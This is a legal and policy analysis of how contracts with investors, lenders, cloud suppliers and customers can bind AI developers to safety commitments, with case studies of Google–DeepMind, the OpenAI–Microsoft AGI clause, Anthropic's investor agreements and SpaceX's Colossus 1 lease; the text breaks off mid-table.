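# Writing AI safety commitments into contracts with investors, lenders, customers and governments

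## How a contract can hold an AI developer to a safety commitment

AI developers make safety commitments in their own policies and, less often, in contracts with others. The policies are far better known. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such documents from large developers. But Anthropic uses separate documents to meet those rules, and it still called its own policy voluntary when it announced the latest rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

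A company can change its own voluntary safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. The changes don't need the agreement of any investor, customer or government.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of its safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors failed to match them.

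Anthropic (2026) had issued three more versions by 26 May, according to its public history. Not all of them loosened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. But anyone who had relied on the February text had no say in these changes. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still described the company's newest safety steps as voluntary and unilateral. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise them over time and looks to legislation to bind the industry.

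A contract can also bind a developer to a safety commitment, and it needs only the parties' signatures. Once the developer makes the commitment in a contract with a counterparty, such as an investor, lender, supplier, customer or government, it cannot change the commitment without the counterparty's consent. If the developer breaks the commitment, the counterparty may demand repayment, terminate the contract, withhold money or sue, depending on the terms.

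A contract that obliges the developer to follow "its safety framework, as amended from time to time" lets the developer weaken its own obligations by amending the framework. To prevent this, the parties can specify the version in force on a given date, or require consent for any amendment that weakens the framework. A fixed version goes out of date quickly, though. By May, a lender that had tied a developer to Anthropic's February text would have been enforcing a policy that lacked the Trust's power over reviewers.

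### The vocabulary, applied to one clause

In a hypothetical contract, a developer promises not to release a new model externally until an agreed evaluator has reported. The evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

A promise written this way is a **covenant**, a contractual commitment to do something, refrain from something, or keep a measure within a limit. It governs what the developer does after signing.

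A **representation** is a statement of fact that one party makes to the other, typically at signing. For example, the contract might state that "the developer has never released a model before an evaluator reported." The investor has a complaint if that statement is false when made. If it is true but the developer releases its next model untested a month later, the investor has no complaint under the representation unless the contract makes the developer repeat the statement at later dates. English and American lawyers also distinguish representations from warranties, but the difference is small enough that Orrick's *A Practical Guide for German Startups Raising International Venture Capital Part 1* (2026) merges the two. Both concern whether a statement is true, so a promise about future releases has to go in a covenant.

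A **condition** makes something the counterparty is due to do depend on the evaluator's report. For example, the investor might pay its second instalment only once the evaluator has reported on the new model. The developer has not promised to wait for the report, so it can release the model early and forgo the money. Losing the money would hurt a company short of cash much more than one with other offers.

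An **event of default**, a term used mainly in loans, is a breach or other event that lets the lender stop lending or demand immediate repayment. The loan agreement lists which events count. If an early release is on the list, the lender has a strong right that it can use quickly, but nothing compels it to do so.

That leaves two ways to excuse the developer. Suppose the developer releases a model two weeks before the evaluator reports, and the lender decides not to use its rights over that breach. This is a **waiver**, and the covenant still applies to the next model. If the two sides instead agree to rewrite the clause so that the evaluator may report up to sixty days after release, that is **renegotiation**, and early release is no longer a breach. The two sides can renegotiate before any breach occurs, in which case outsiders may never learn that the promise was once stronger.

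### Five working parts of a safety clause

The invented clause is too short to use. A workable version has five parts, and a weakness in any one can make the others useless.

| Part | Question | In the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | What must the developer do or not do? | Make no release without the evaluator's report |
| Trigger | When does the obligation apply? | Whenever the developer plans to release a new model outside the company |
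| Means of finding out | How does the counterparty learn of a breach? | The developer gives sixty days' notice, and the evaluator sends its report directly to the investor |
| Consequence | What may the counterparty do about a breach? | Withhold the next instalment of its investment |
| Who may waive | Who can excuse a breach? | The investor, in writing |

This clause requires the evaluator only to report, so the developer could receive a damning report and release the model the next day without breaching anything. A stronger clause would require the model to be safe enough, but someone would then have to define "safe enough", and courts do not always try. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's legal toolkit for agreements about advanced AI, compares two American publishing cases. In 1989 a federal appeals court accepted a duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence",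 because the standards of the book trade gave the phrase a meaning. In 1981 a federal court in New York refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because it had no objective standard for measuring those efforts. A promise of "adequate safeguards" for an AI model looks close to the 1981 case, because the AI industry has few settled standards. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that there are not yet well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of its risk reports.

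External release is a useful trigger for a safety commitment because it is easy to observe. But it misses whatever the developer does with a model in-house, and Williams and Freund note that models can be dangerous before their public release. A trigger based on capability would cover those models, but Anthropic's experience with such thresholds is discouraging. The company found its pre-set levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, yet the tests do not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. A developer might not do the same if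 it were arguing with a lender over the same doubt and a loan were at stake. One remedy in O'Keefe's toolkit is expert determination, in which the parties agree in advance to be bound by a named expert's decision on a technical question.

A contract could improve most on a voluntary framework by giving a counterparty the means to find out whether the developer is keeping its commitment. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model (a very high bar) and the public version leaves out material that a safety researcher would need. Williams and Freund conclude that the system still rests largely on self-reporting. A counterparty can bargain for notice, records and access that the public will never get. Contracts can also limit disclosure, and Anthropic lists obligations to third parties among its reasons for redacting what it publishes.

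The consequence of breaking a commitment can be too severe or too mild to hold the developer to it. If the investor's only right is to withdraw from the whole deal, it is unlikely to do so over a release that came two weeks early. If the developer loses only a small instalment, it may treat the loss as a fee for keeping to its own release schedule.

A developer with one investor can get a breach waived in a single conversation. If a loan comes from thirty banks and a waiver needs a majority of them, the developer has more people to persuade, and more people who may reveal the breach.

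### Which way the promise runs

All of the above assumes that the developer binds itself, but many safety terms in AI contracts bind the other party instead. In a usage restriction, an AI vendor forbids its customer certain uses of a model, so only the customer can breach it. The vendor monitors compliance, decides whether to cut off access, and may waive the restriction.

News reports can easily confuse usage restrictions with a developer's own safety commitments, since both are safety terms in an AI contract. Even a strict usage restriction doesn't limit how the developer trains, tests or releases its models. It also depends on the vendor's willingness to enforce it against a paying customer. A large customer may refuse the restriction and ask for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for any legal purpose, including those the vendor's policy prohibits.

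Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This should stop the company from accidentally signing away a safeguard. But the check is internal, and a company that controls both documents can remove an inconsistency by changing either the policy or the contract.

### What people have proposed

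Little has been written about safety covenants for AI developers, and the best-developed proposal for a binding contract is about money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, with the share rising as profits grow relative to the world economy. In its illustration, a firm earns $5 trillion in a year when gross world product is $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the rest, for a total of about $488 billion. For a firm with a 1% chance of ever earning that much, the paper estimates that the expected cost at the time of signing is only about $650 million.

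That gap makes the scheme attractive but also weak, because a firm that made a promise when it cost little has every reason to look for a way out when keeping it costs a great deal. A covenant against early release has the same problem, since it costs the developer little until there is an alarming model to hold back. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that firms might circumvent their clause, legally or otherwise, and leave the design of monitoring and enforcement to later work.

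A law student took up part of that work and shelved it in 2023. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that under English law a developer close to a windfall would usually do better to breach, because it would then have to pay only if the other side won in court, which would require the developer's own communications and technical records. Two of the post's suggested repairs apply directly to safety clauses: agreeing on monitoring or regular disclosure from the start, and listing particular acts that automatically entitle the counterparty to sue. The post also warns against a purely charitable promise, for which the other side gives nothing in return, because English courts will not order a party to perform one. A safety covenant in an investment agreement at least avoids that problem, since the investor is paying.

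*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors, purchasers and investors should put a price on AI risk, with the help of standardised disclosures. Under its proposal, investors would act through due diligence, or investigating a company. A covenant on testing or release is not among its four main levers.

Practising lawyers have been putting AI terms into deal documents, but for narrower purposes. Miller (2026), in *How the Current AI Investment Boom Is Reshaping Commercial Contracts*, reports that businesses and investors increasingly ask for representations and warranties specific to AI, with a sharper focus on data rights. The law firm Day Pitney describes one such representation in the model share purchase agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, the American trade body for venture investors. In it, the company states that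 it uses generative AI tools in line with licences and laws and, with some exceptions, does not feed them confidential information. Investors can therefore get AI terms into standard paperwork when they want to, but these terms protect the value of the investor's purchase and do not address catastrophic risk.

### The main doubt

An investor usually gains when a model ships early, as does a lender whose interest is paid from the model's revenue or a customer who has been waiting for it. The party entitled to object under a safety clause therefore often profits from the conduct in question. When such a party will enforce the clause anyway depends largely on its incentives, which the cases bear on.

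The parties can also agree to cancel the term. Calling the clause permanent does not help, because, as O'Keefe notes, contract law usually protects the parties' right to change their agreement and usually does not let them give up that right. A developer that accepted a covenant when it needed money may also have more bargaining power a few years later, when other investors are interested, and can then ask for the covenant's removal as a condition of the next deal. O'Keefe suggests making the stronger side pay heavily if renegotiation fails. That protects a counterparty that wants to keep the clause, but it does not help when both sides want to remove it.

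The most likely fix for that case is to add a party with no commercial stake, perhaps the evaluator or a trust, and require its signature for any waiver or amendment. However, the developer and the investor would both have to agree to add it.

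## Investors: Google's agreement with DeepMind and Microsoft's with OpenAI

In a safety covenant, the developer makes a promise that the investor can enforce. In the best-known agreements between AI developers and their large backers, the backer instead made the concession, and the developer had to defend it. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, and OpenAI took Microsoft's investment in 2019. Both developers wanted to keep the richer company from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks.

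### DeepMind's Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $600 million in January 2014. Five years later, *DeepMind and Google*, an article by Hodson in The Economist's magazine *1843*, gave the first public account of the safety terms. It reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement put any AGI that DeepMind might create under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, as part of an arrangement to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

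The text of the agreement is not public. Hodson learned its terms from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, who thought the board had solid legal backing. A second unnamed source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions. Outsiders therefore don't know how the agreement defined AGI, who else was on the board, or what DeepMind could do if Google overrode it.

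TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had also obtained a promise that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. An independent ethics board, possibly the one in Hodson's article, met only once, and Google soon replaced it with its AI Principles, a company-wide policy. The policy did not rule out military customers, and Google could interpret and amend it alone. By 2024 Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind technology to militaries, and nearly 200 DeepMind workers had signed a letter asking the company to stop. According to Fortune (2026), Google later signed an agreement with the Pentagon, which more than 600 employees protested.

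The founders had meanwhile asked for more independence. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (The Verge, May 2021) summarises what unnamed sources told Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal. The founders suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, citing the money it had invested, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. A council of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. On the record, DeepMind confirmed only that it had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team in 2023. In August 2026, engineers told Fortune that they feared the remaining firewall was breaking down, which Google disputed.

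Even if the Review Agreement was as strong as Hodson's source believed, DeepMind would have had to enforce it against its only shareholder. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, and the directors decide whether the subsidiary sues. The founders might have had their own rights if they had signed personally, but nobody has reported that they did. Their practical leverage was that they and their staff could leave. Hodson lists the staff's loyalty to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, among Hassabis's sources of power over Google.

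Google owned DeepMind, but it did not own the British hospitals that had contracts with DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division, and the hospitals got three days' notice. But DeepMind told Hodson that no hospital's contract would move to Google without that hospital's consent. The hospitals could not stop the reorganisation, but each could apparently keep its own contract out of it.

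### What the AGI clause took from Microsoft

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was between two separate companies, so each could in principle sue the other. It began in July 2019, when OpenAI needed money for computing power. Building a product would have changed OpenAI's focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

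The agreement came to include a clause that, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), would make Microsoft's commercial rights null and void once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 wording suggests more narrowly that Microsoft would keep its licence to older models but get no rights to the AGI itself. Even then, the licence would lose much of its commercial value, because customers would have little reason to buy older models from Microsoft if OpenAI were selling something much better.

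OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition may be adequate for a mission statement, but it is a poor trigger for a contract because it doesn't specify which jobs count, how to compare a machine with a person, or whether the system must already be doing the work or only be able to. Microsoft could have lost its most valuable AI asset if OpenAI, which stood to gain, had judged that AGI had been reached.

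The companies reportedly adopted a more concrete test in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI gave its investors, the agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The agreement itself remained undisclosed, and this account comes from Willison, who quotes TechCrunch's summary of a December 2024 report by The Information.

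The profit test shifted the clause's protection toward Microsoft, giving it back much of what the bare clause had taken away. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and under the test Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI had a system capable of generating enough profit to pay those investors in full. The parties could still have disagreed about whether the test was met, because it depended on a system's *ability* to generate the profits, which someone would have had to forecast.

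### Whether it was a safety term

Strictly speaking, the clause was a term about ownership, and it did not require anyone to do anything about a dangerous model. OpenAI could have declared that it had built AGI and released it the next day without breaching the clause. It could also have built a system with alarming capabilities, declined to call it AGI, and kept licensing it to Microsoft. The profit test made the trigger an even worse indicator of danger, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon long before it earned $100 billion, and a very profitable model might be fairly harmless.

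The clause did have an indirect connection with safety. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its nonprofit board would have found it harder to withhold a model that Microsoft had a right to sell. The clause removed that right at the point where the board might most want to hold back. But it protected the public only if OpenAI wanted to be more cautious than Microsoft, because it gave Microsoft no right to object if OpenAI wanted to move faster.

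OpenAI also had reason not to use the clause. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing, and declaring AGI would have started a dispute with Microsoft over an undefined word, or later over a profit forecast. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the finance columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, sends its investors a cheque for their capped return and says goodbye. The investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to those terms. In practice, Microsoft renegotiated the clause while AGI was still undeclared.

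### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI (2025) announced the first rewrite on 28 October, when it was reorganising as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the reorganisation and afterwards held a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth roughly $135 billion.

Under the new agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. This is close to the expert determination in O'Keefe's toolkit, and it meant that Microsoft would no longer have to rely on OpenAI's judgment alone. The announcement did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them, or give a definition of AGI for them to apply.

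The two companies also reduced the consequences of the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would cover models built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue-share agreement would still end, as would its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if they had not already expired in 2030. But Microsoft would no longer lose access to the most powerful models, which had been the main effect of the original clause.

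Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models would come "with appropriate safety guardrails", the nearest thing to a safety term in any of the public summaries. The announcement does not specify who must put the guardrails in place, what they must prevent, or who judges whether they are appropriate. The full contract may well define the phrase, but if it is no more precise, a court might find the phrase as hard to enforce as the "best efforts" promise in the 1981 publishing case. Either way, the guardrails apply to Microsoft's use of the models, and nothing in the summary suggests that Microsoft could use them to stop OpenAI from releasing one.

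Two other terms could be taken for safety measures. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds, set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. This term shows that the parties could write a workable technical trigger when they wanted one, because computing power is far easier to measure than "adequate safeguards". However, it restricts Microsoft, a potential rival, and doesn't limit OpenAI's own training runs. The other term lets OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they "meet requisite capability criteria". It is unclear from the summary whether these criteria would keep dangerous models from being published or protect the models Microsoft sells from free competitors.

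Microsoft's research rights covered models intended only for research or for use inside OpenAI. The announcement does not discuss it, but this is relevant to safety because a clause triggered by public release would not cover those models. However, Microsoft had bargained for the right to use OpenAI's methods. To check whether OpenAI was following its safety framework, it would need other rights, such as a right to see test results or to be told about incidents, and the announced terms include neither.

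### The end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft said that nothing in their relationship had changed. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it stayed the same, Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the revenue share continued as before.

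Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that changed the licence and the revenue share. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Their reading is hard to dispute, since the October agreement had tied the payments to AGI and the April one expressly removed that link. The February statement described the contract as it stood that day and gave outsiders no right to keep the terms unchanged.

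| Announced terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 October 2025 | OpenAI, under a reported profit test from 2023 | Loses its commercial rights |
| From 28 October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Keeps its rights to models and products until 2032, but loses exclusivity, research rights and the revenue share |
| From 27 April 2026 | No role for AGI announced | Has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and receives payments through 2030 |

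The new terms made Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue more certain. Under the October terms, that share would have ended early if the expert panel had found that OpenAI had built AGI, and nobody could know when that would happen. Now the payments would continue even if OpenAI built AGI soon. Microsoft also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and it remained a major shareholder.

The April deal limited what OpenAI owed Microsoft by ending the revenue share in 2030 and capping the total. The October announcement had given no end date except AGI, so a sceptical panel could have kept OpenAI paying for many years. The April deal also let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, whereas in February Microsoft's Azure had still been the only cloud allowed to host one main form of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had just taken on Amazon as a partner, so that freedom was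 probably worth more to it than a right to declare AGI that it might never have been able to use.

Each company therefore had a commercial reason to drop the clause. The people who might have lost by its removal were those who had hoped OpenAI's nonprofit would one day use it to keep a dangerous system out of commercial hands, and they had no say in the amendment. There was no reported breach or lawsuit. Contract law generally lets the parties who agreed to a clause agree to remove it, and the two companies did so.

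Outsiders can't tell whether the guardrails are still in force. The April announcement doesn't mention them, the expert panel or AGI. The contract may still require them, since Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and could well cover systems that the October agreement would have called post-AGI. Or the companies may have deleted the requirement along with the concept of AGI, on which it depended. This uncertainty is a serious weakness in a safety term meant to reassure the public.

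### The GPT-4 release in India

Microsoft bypassed a safety review of an OpenAI model at least once. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a large risk, but was concerned about the precedent, because OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful.

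TechCrunch describes the board as OpenAI's. In an October 2023 account of its AI safety policies, Microsoft called it a joint board of the two companies and dated its review process to 2021. Microsoft's description is probably more accurate, since Microsoft was a member, and it would mean that the company skipped a check it had helped to create.

That does not make it a breach of contract. Microsoft described the review as something the companies had set up before any law or outside commitment required it, and neither company has published a contract term that made the board's approval a condition of release. OpenAI's announcements of October 2025 and of February and April 2026 set out many of the partnership's main terms, and none of those terms concerns the board. The undisclosed agreements may contain such a term. On the public evidence, though, the review was an internal procedure the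 two companies shared, and either could ignore it without being liable to the other.

The only reported consequence was for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site that covered the testimony, lists the India release among the concerns that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire him in November 2023, though the site is not a strong source for the board's reasoning. Altman returned within days. There are no reports that OpenAI suspended Microsoft's licence, withheld a model or claimed damages.

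OpenAI had clear reasons to let the release pass. Microsoft was its investor, its cloud supplier and its largest route to customers, and the model had done no obvious harm. Terminating the licence would have been far too drastic a response to a limited release in one country. A smaller remedy might have been usable, such as suspending Microsoft's access to the next model until the board had completed its review. The suspension would have had to be automatic, because OpenAI had too much to lose from a quarrel to be relied on to invoke it.

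### What investors in Anthropic have bargained for

Anthropic's investment agreements show that large technology companies attach detailed conditions to their money. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Google would invest $10 billion immediately, at a $350 billion valuation, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets.

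Such terms are usually secret. According to Siegler's *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, the New York Times learned the size of Google's holding in Anthropic from Anthropic's own lawyers. The figure was blacked out in the court documents, but the lawyers sent the newspaper an unredacted copy. Much more became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq and attached 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom.

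According to the exhibits, Google can tie its $30 billion to targets for Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Amazon's funding also depends on milestones, some of them measured in computing capacity. Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (a form of debt) instead of cash rent for chips. Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest, and those issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%, a difference of $400 million a year on $10 billion of notes.

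These contracts contain most of the terms that a safety covenant would need. Payments arrive in instalments, each side can check the milestones, and Broadcom can respond to a breach in graduated steps, which is much easier than ending the contract. A lawyer could adapt any of these terms to safety, for example by charging 13% while an outside evaluator's report on a new model was overdue.

The milestones described so far, however, reward revenue and chips, and revenue targets discourage caution. If Anthropic held back a model for three months because its safeguards were not ready, it might miss a target that unlocks part of Google's $30 billion. The contract would create pressure to release early even if Google did not want that. Anthropic can currently afford to resist this pressure, since it had about $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Mowshowitz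 also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need either a great deal of revenue or much more investment.

The agreements may still contain safety terms, because large parts of them are redacted, including the revenue targets, the capacity units and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. The rule that permits redaction covers only information that the company treats as both confidential and not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision. A clause that let Google or Amazon block the release of a new Claude model would surely be material, so Anthropic would have trouble justifying its redaction. It could more easily redact a weaker term, such as a duty to send an investor copies of safety reports.

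Anthropic presents its safety commitments to investors mainly as a matter of governance. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe it as a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

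The strategic partners have little formal power. They are the main holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, which carries no votes except where the law requires them. A partner worried about safety would have to rely on its contracts or its importance as a supplier. The arrangement also prevents a partner from using votes to push Anthropic towards faster releases, the danger that concerned DeepMind's founders and OpenAI. Amazon's 12% ceiling has a similar effect. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting stock, though the founders' majority limits the buyer's influence.

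The Trust comes closer than any investor to being the disinterested party whose consent could be required before anyone weakened a safety clause. Mowshowitz doubts that it would fill that role. He reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. An investment agreement could give the Trust a separate right to refuse waivers. The founders and employees could not remove that right on their own, because the investor would also have to agree. This arrangement would limit the investor's own freedom to make a later deal with Anthropic, so the investor would probably want something in return.

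## Compute and cloud suppliers: SpaceX's lease to Anthropic and cloud terms of use

AI developers constantly need chips to train models and run them for customers. Few own enough, so they rent computing power, or compute, from cloud companies and other data-centre owners. A supplier that thinks a customer has broken a promise can block the customer's access within hours, without going to court. The customer then has to sue, and may have to run its business without the chips in the meantime. A lender that demands early repayment has no such control, because a borrower that refuses to pay still has the money.

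If a supplier cuts off a developer, only the work on that supplier's chips stops. The developer normally keeps its models and can move them to another supplier with spare capacity. The threat of a cut-off is therefore strongest when chips are scarce and the developer rents most of its chips from one company.

### The lease of Colossus 1

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in early 2026. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips most used for AI. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at an eightyfold annual rate, while SpaceX had chips that Grok's users did not need and was about to sell shares to the public. SpaceX had also struggled to connect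 Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026).

Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, wrote on X after meeting its senior staff that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm ...". Willison (2026) quotes the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and calls the condition a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

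SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the filing for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated as nearly $45 billion in all. But either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. It put the total number of GPUs at about 325,000, because the deal also covered part of a newer data centre, Colossus 2. Anthropic would keep ownership of its models and data.

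Musk described the deal differently on 28 May, as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice after that. He may have been describing the shortest time the lease could last, since three months without notice plus 90 days of notice comes to about 180 days. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* instead treats his account as contradicting the three-year figure. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but might need the chips back for a reason unrelated to safety, "if compute gets super tight".

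### Whether the harm clause is in the contract

No public document confirms that the contract contains the harm clause. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release did not mention it. SpaceX's June filing describes the price, the notice period and SpaceX's freedom to take capacity back for its own projects, but no right tied to harm. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors (2026) quote in *Anthropic and SpaceX* from Anthropic's October registration statement do not include such a right either.

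The full contract might have settled the question. On 29 May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because the contract was ordinary business and the company did not substantially depend on it. SpaceX argued that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and that other customers would readily take the chips.

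The summaries are weak evidence against the clause. SpaceX's new shareholders would have wanted to know about a right to end a $15 billion-a-year contract overnight, so its absence from the summaries suggests that no such right exists. But the summaries may have left it out, or Musk may have meant an understanding reached in conversation. He may also have been describing the ordinary right to cancel and naming one occasion for using it.

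### What the clause would add to a right to cancel

If SpaceX can cancel for any reason, it can cancel because Claude has harmed people, without having to define harm, produce evidence or persuade a judge. A separate harm clause could at most let SpaceX cut Anthropic off immediately instead of after 90 days. That delay could matter a great deal if a model were doing damage, but it would also give Anthropic time to move its work elsewhere.

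A free right to cancel is nonetheless a poor substitute for a safety covenant. A covenant gives the developer a reason to behave well, because it keeps its funding or chips if it does. SpaceX could take back Colossus 1 because Grok needed the space, even if Anthropic followed its safety framework perfectly, or let Anthropic neglect the framework and keep the chips for as long as SpaceX wanted the rent. The threat of cancellation would influence Anthropic's conduct only if Anthropic believed that SpaceX would cancel over safety and not otherwise, and Musk had publicly named another reason. Anthropic can also leave on the same terms, so a supplier that made strict safety demands might lose the customer.

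Musk's sentence has only two of the five working parts of a safety clause, a severe consequence and a party that can waive it. It doesn't require Anthropic to test anything or to tell SpaceX about incidents. Its trigger is harm that has already happened, which is late for a catastrophic risk, and nobody has said what counts as harm to humanity.

SpaceX's contract with Google shows how precise a compute agreement can be. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* describes a deal for about 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month. If SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September 2026, or within a one-month grace period after that, Google could terminate the contract or take fewer chips at a lower fee. A safety clause could similarly let the supplier cut a developer's capacity by a tenth while an evaluator's report is overdue.

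### A rival as the judge

SpaceX trains Grok, which competes with Claude. Willison presumes that Musk would personally decide what counts as harm, and nothing public suggests that anyone else would. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so it may have too much reason to enforce a safety clause, whereas an investor or customer may have too little. Cutting off Anthropic would weaken a competitor and free chips for Grok, and in a shortage SpaceX could rent them to someone else. It would therefore be hard to tell whether an accusation of harm was commercially motivated. If Anthropic expected to be accused whatever it did, it would spend its effort on finding other suppliers. It would also resist giving SpaceX the test results and incident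 reports needed to judge it fairly, because these often reveal what a model can do.

The parties could solve much of this by letting an independent expert decide, as OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to do in October 2025 on whether AGI had been reached. SpaceX would have less reason to accept such a limit while it could cancel freely.

### The lease since May

SpaceX has not reclaimed the chips. According to the published terms, SpaceX and Anthropic have enlarged the deal and made it harder to leave.

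| Terms as described | Price | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month | On 90 days' notice |
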